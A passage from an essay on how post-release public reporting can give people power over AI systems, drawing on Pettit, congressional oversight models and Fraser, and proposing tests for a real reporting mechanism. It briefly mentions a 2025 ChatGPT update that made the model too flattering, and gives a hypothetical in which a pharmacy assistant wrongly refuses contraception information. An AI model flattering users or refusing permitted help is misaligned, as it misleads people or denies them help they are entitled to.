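Reports could still supply the information that Rousseau thought citizens needed. The pharmacy could give its findings to a randomly chosen panel of customers, including people who had never complained, and ask them what the assistant should do for everyone. The panel's decision would approximate a general will better than the number of complaints does, though Rousseau would have preferred that the members not discuss the question with each other. Dai and colleagues are right if "shape" means that reports inform such a decision, but wrong if it means that an administrator can calculate the general will from the reports.

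### Contestation instead of consent

Maas and Moreno Inglés rely on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind. The subjects of a benevolent dictator live well only as long as the dictator wishes. Similarly, a company that consults the public voluntarily can decide whom to invite, which suggestions to take seriously and when to stop. OpenAI had this kind of discretion over GPT-4o, since it made the decisions to restore the model and later to retire it.

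In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that power stops being arbitrary when people can always contest it effectively. This requires decisions based on reasons that people can challenge, a channel for the challenge and a forum that will hear it fairly. He does not require everyone to consent to every decision, which would be impossible.

This gives Dai and colleagues a better second step than consent does. We can ask whether someone with a good objection could get a model's behaviour changed, without having to ask whether hundreds of millions of people agreed to that behaviour or whether closing a browser window withdraws their agreement.

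It also gives less weight to how many people complain. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant refuses to discuss contraception with a 19-year-old customer because it misjudges her age. Her objection is equally valid whether two people or 2,000 have had the same experience. Other people's reports help prove that the refusal was not an isolated error, and they make the problem more urgent. But if the pharmacy considers a complaint only after enough people have made it to reach an action threshold, she cannot contest the decision on her own.

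Dai and colleagues compare consultation before release to an election, and say that this leaves out the public's continuing influence afterwards. But elections provide some of that influence, because they recur and let voters remove a government based on its record. On this comparison, AI governance mainly lacks this power of removal, and a report is more like a letter to a member of parliament than a vote.

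Letting people report problems has some value even when their reports don't change the outcome. Wielinga and Buijsman cite studies in which people were more satisfied with a decision, even an unfavourable one, if they thought the process was fair, and having a chance to speak was part of what made it seem fair. In one experiment, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could try out other divisions and discuss them, even though 80% of the groups kept the original result. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect.

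Wielinga and Buijsman accept that the participants may have valued being heard, or may just have found the algorithm's division hard to improve. A company might be tempted to exploit the result, since it suggests that people can feel fairly treated without any change in what happens to them. A survey of user satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a reporting system gives people any power.

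### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in how the US Congress supervises government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two methods. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency actions for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols waste time on actions that harm nobody and miss most of those that do harm.

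Individual reports are fire alarms, and checks of usage data are police patrols. Which works better depends on how many people notice the harm. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant makes a certain dangerous mistake in one conversation in 10,000, or ten times in a month of 100,000 conversations:

| Method | Chance of catching at least one case in the month |
|---|---|
| Staff check 1,000 random conversations | About 10% |
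| Customers report, and one in five affected customers does so | About 89% |
| Customers report, and one in 100 affected customers does so | About 10% |

If customers can recognise the mistake, the alarm is far better than reading 1% of the conversations and costs the pharmacy almost nothing. Otherwise, it is no better.

Alarms also favour people who know how to use them. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe groups pulling them when dissatisfied with an agency's decisions, and a group has to be organised to do that. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes that alarms attract headlines, while politicians gain little from routine inspection. An AI company has a similar incentive to deal with the complaints that embarrass it. Monitoring therefore needs patrols as well if it is to serve people who rarely complain. MacDonald and McGrath note that congressional committees do spend considerable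 resources on monitoring.

The comparison also shows a gap in the fifth step, the claim that aggregated reporting gives people a way to object. Congress can respond to an alarm by changing the law or cutting an agency's budget, but a charity that collects reports about a chatbot can respond only with publicity or a lawsuit.

### Whose complaints count

People choose whether to report problems, and some groups report much less than others. This would disqualify reports as votes but not as objections, since an objection can be right even if the people who raise it aren't representative. Similarly, a court doesn't reject a claim because the claimant is unusually willing to sue. But an administrator who treats reports as objections can't say that they express what "the public" wants, and has to look for harm among people who don't report.

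The administrator decides what counts as a problem. A free-text box helps, but the administrator still decides how to use the text and how much proof to require. Wielinga and Buijsman describe how people of colour who speak about small everyday slights are sometimes asked to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding. They are formally included, but the rules make their experience impossible to establish. Similarly, someone whom a chatbot had slowly isolated from friends would be unable to establish this through a form that requires a transcript of one bad answer. The administrator could let outsiders help write the categories, and publish how many reports it rejected and why.

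Common complaints can keep rare ones from being addressed. Suppose the pharmacy groups its complaints each month, starts with the largest group, and has time for only five. Thousands of customers who find the assistant slow will always come before 30 blind customers whose screen readers can't read its dose tables. The statistical test for over-represented groups can help, but only if the administrator thought of blind customers as a group and asked about blindness.

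In a 1990 essay, the philosopher Nancy Fraser argued that members of subordinated groups often need spaces of their own, which she called counterpublics, to work out what is happening to them before they can persuade anyone else. One of her examples is the feminist movement, which produced terms such as "sexual harassment". Before women had the term, a complaints form could hardly have listed it as a category, and many women might not have known that others had the same complaint.

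Dai and colleagues mention counterpublics but leave them to future work. One practical response is to let such groups run their own reporting, as the drivers and researchers behind FairFare did, and to give them access to the operator's data. Even Rousseau, who disliked factions, offers some support for this. He wrote that if a state must have them, it is best to have as many as possible and to keep them from becoming unequal.

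**Reporting can become unpaid work for the company.** People who describe a fault in detail do some of the company's testing. Wielinga and Buijsman call the general problem epistemic exploitation, in which one group repeatedly benefits from another's knowledge and gives nothing in return. They suggest paying participants, which would at least make the arrangement no worse than other paid work. Reporters might also reasonably see a repaired product as their return, if they get one.

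A company that pays people for reports can still present their cooperation as approval. It could cite a million reports as evidence of its openness, even if it acted on none of them. Maas and Moreno Inglés call this "participation-washing". Refusing to report faults is a poor defence because it leaves other people exposed to them. It makes more sense to judge the company by how it responds to reports, not by how many it receives.

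### Useful, necessary or sufficient

Three claims are easily confused. The most modest is that reporting after release is *useful* to democratic governance. This is hard to deny, because voters, courts and legislators can't respond to harms they don't know about, and the fare data that drivers pooled through FairFare helped them to organise.

A stronger claim is that democratic AI requires this kind of oversight. Dai and colleagues call the public's ability to raise problems collectively after release a "critical ingredient" of democratic AI. Pettit's argument supports their claim when an operator's decisions are hard to avoid, because people must then have some way to contest those decisions once they have felt the effects. But aggregated individual reporting is only one way. People can also go to court, elect a government that regulates the company, or rely on inspectors and trade unions.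 Reporting is closest to indispensable when each person sees only their own case, as with a rejected loan application, because the other routes then depend on someone having compiled the cases.

Reporting is not sufficient for legitimacy, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that it is. A company could conscientiously collect reports and fix every fault in them while building something most people would have refused if asked. Maas and Moreno Inglés would add that reporting doesn't change ownership. They trace the power of AI companies partly to their control of computing resources, and want to explore alternatives such as cooperatives. A cooperative might not be able to afford to train a leading model, but reporting still doesn't change who decides what to build.

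### Five tests for a real mechanism

The arguments above suggest what to look for in an actual reporting system. For the pharmacy, the tests might work like this:

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open to non-users | Relatives, carers and doctors can report on a public web page | Only customers who have logged in can see the form |
| Published findings | The pharmacy publishes the main problems, and the reports it rejected, on fixed dates | It publishes a summary when the news is good |
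| Duty to answer with reasons | Staff must explain by a deadline why they did or didn't act | Reporters get an automatic thank-you |
| Independent appeal | An outside reviewer who can see the conversations can reconsider a refusal | The same team takes a second look |
| Power to force a change | A regulator can order the pharmacy to repair or switch off a function | The reviewer makes recommendations that the pharmacy can ignore |

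Maas and Moreno Inglés propose a similar approach, which they call "participation teeth", for the design stage. The law would require an independent person trained in including affected people to take part. Developers would have to disclose what the affected people told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. Maas and Moreno Inglés criticize the EU's AI Act for telling companies to involve outsiders "when relevant" or "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the companies.

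OpenAI responded quickly when a 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering, and its second explanation was fairly candid. Its response would still fail most of these tests, because nobody outside the company could have appealed if it had kept the update. The US road-safety regulator comes closer to passing, because it publishes documents from its investigations and can order some changes. But people who complain to it about a car have no general right to a reasoned answer, and neither do people who use the EU's right to complain about AI.

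The power to force a change also needs limits. If 5,000 reports automatically switched off a function, an organised group could take it away from everyone else, while 30 blind customers would be too few to force a repair. The reviewer should have to investigate after receiving a large number of reports or a single well-documented one, and should base any order on the evidence.
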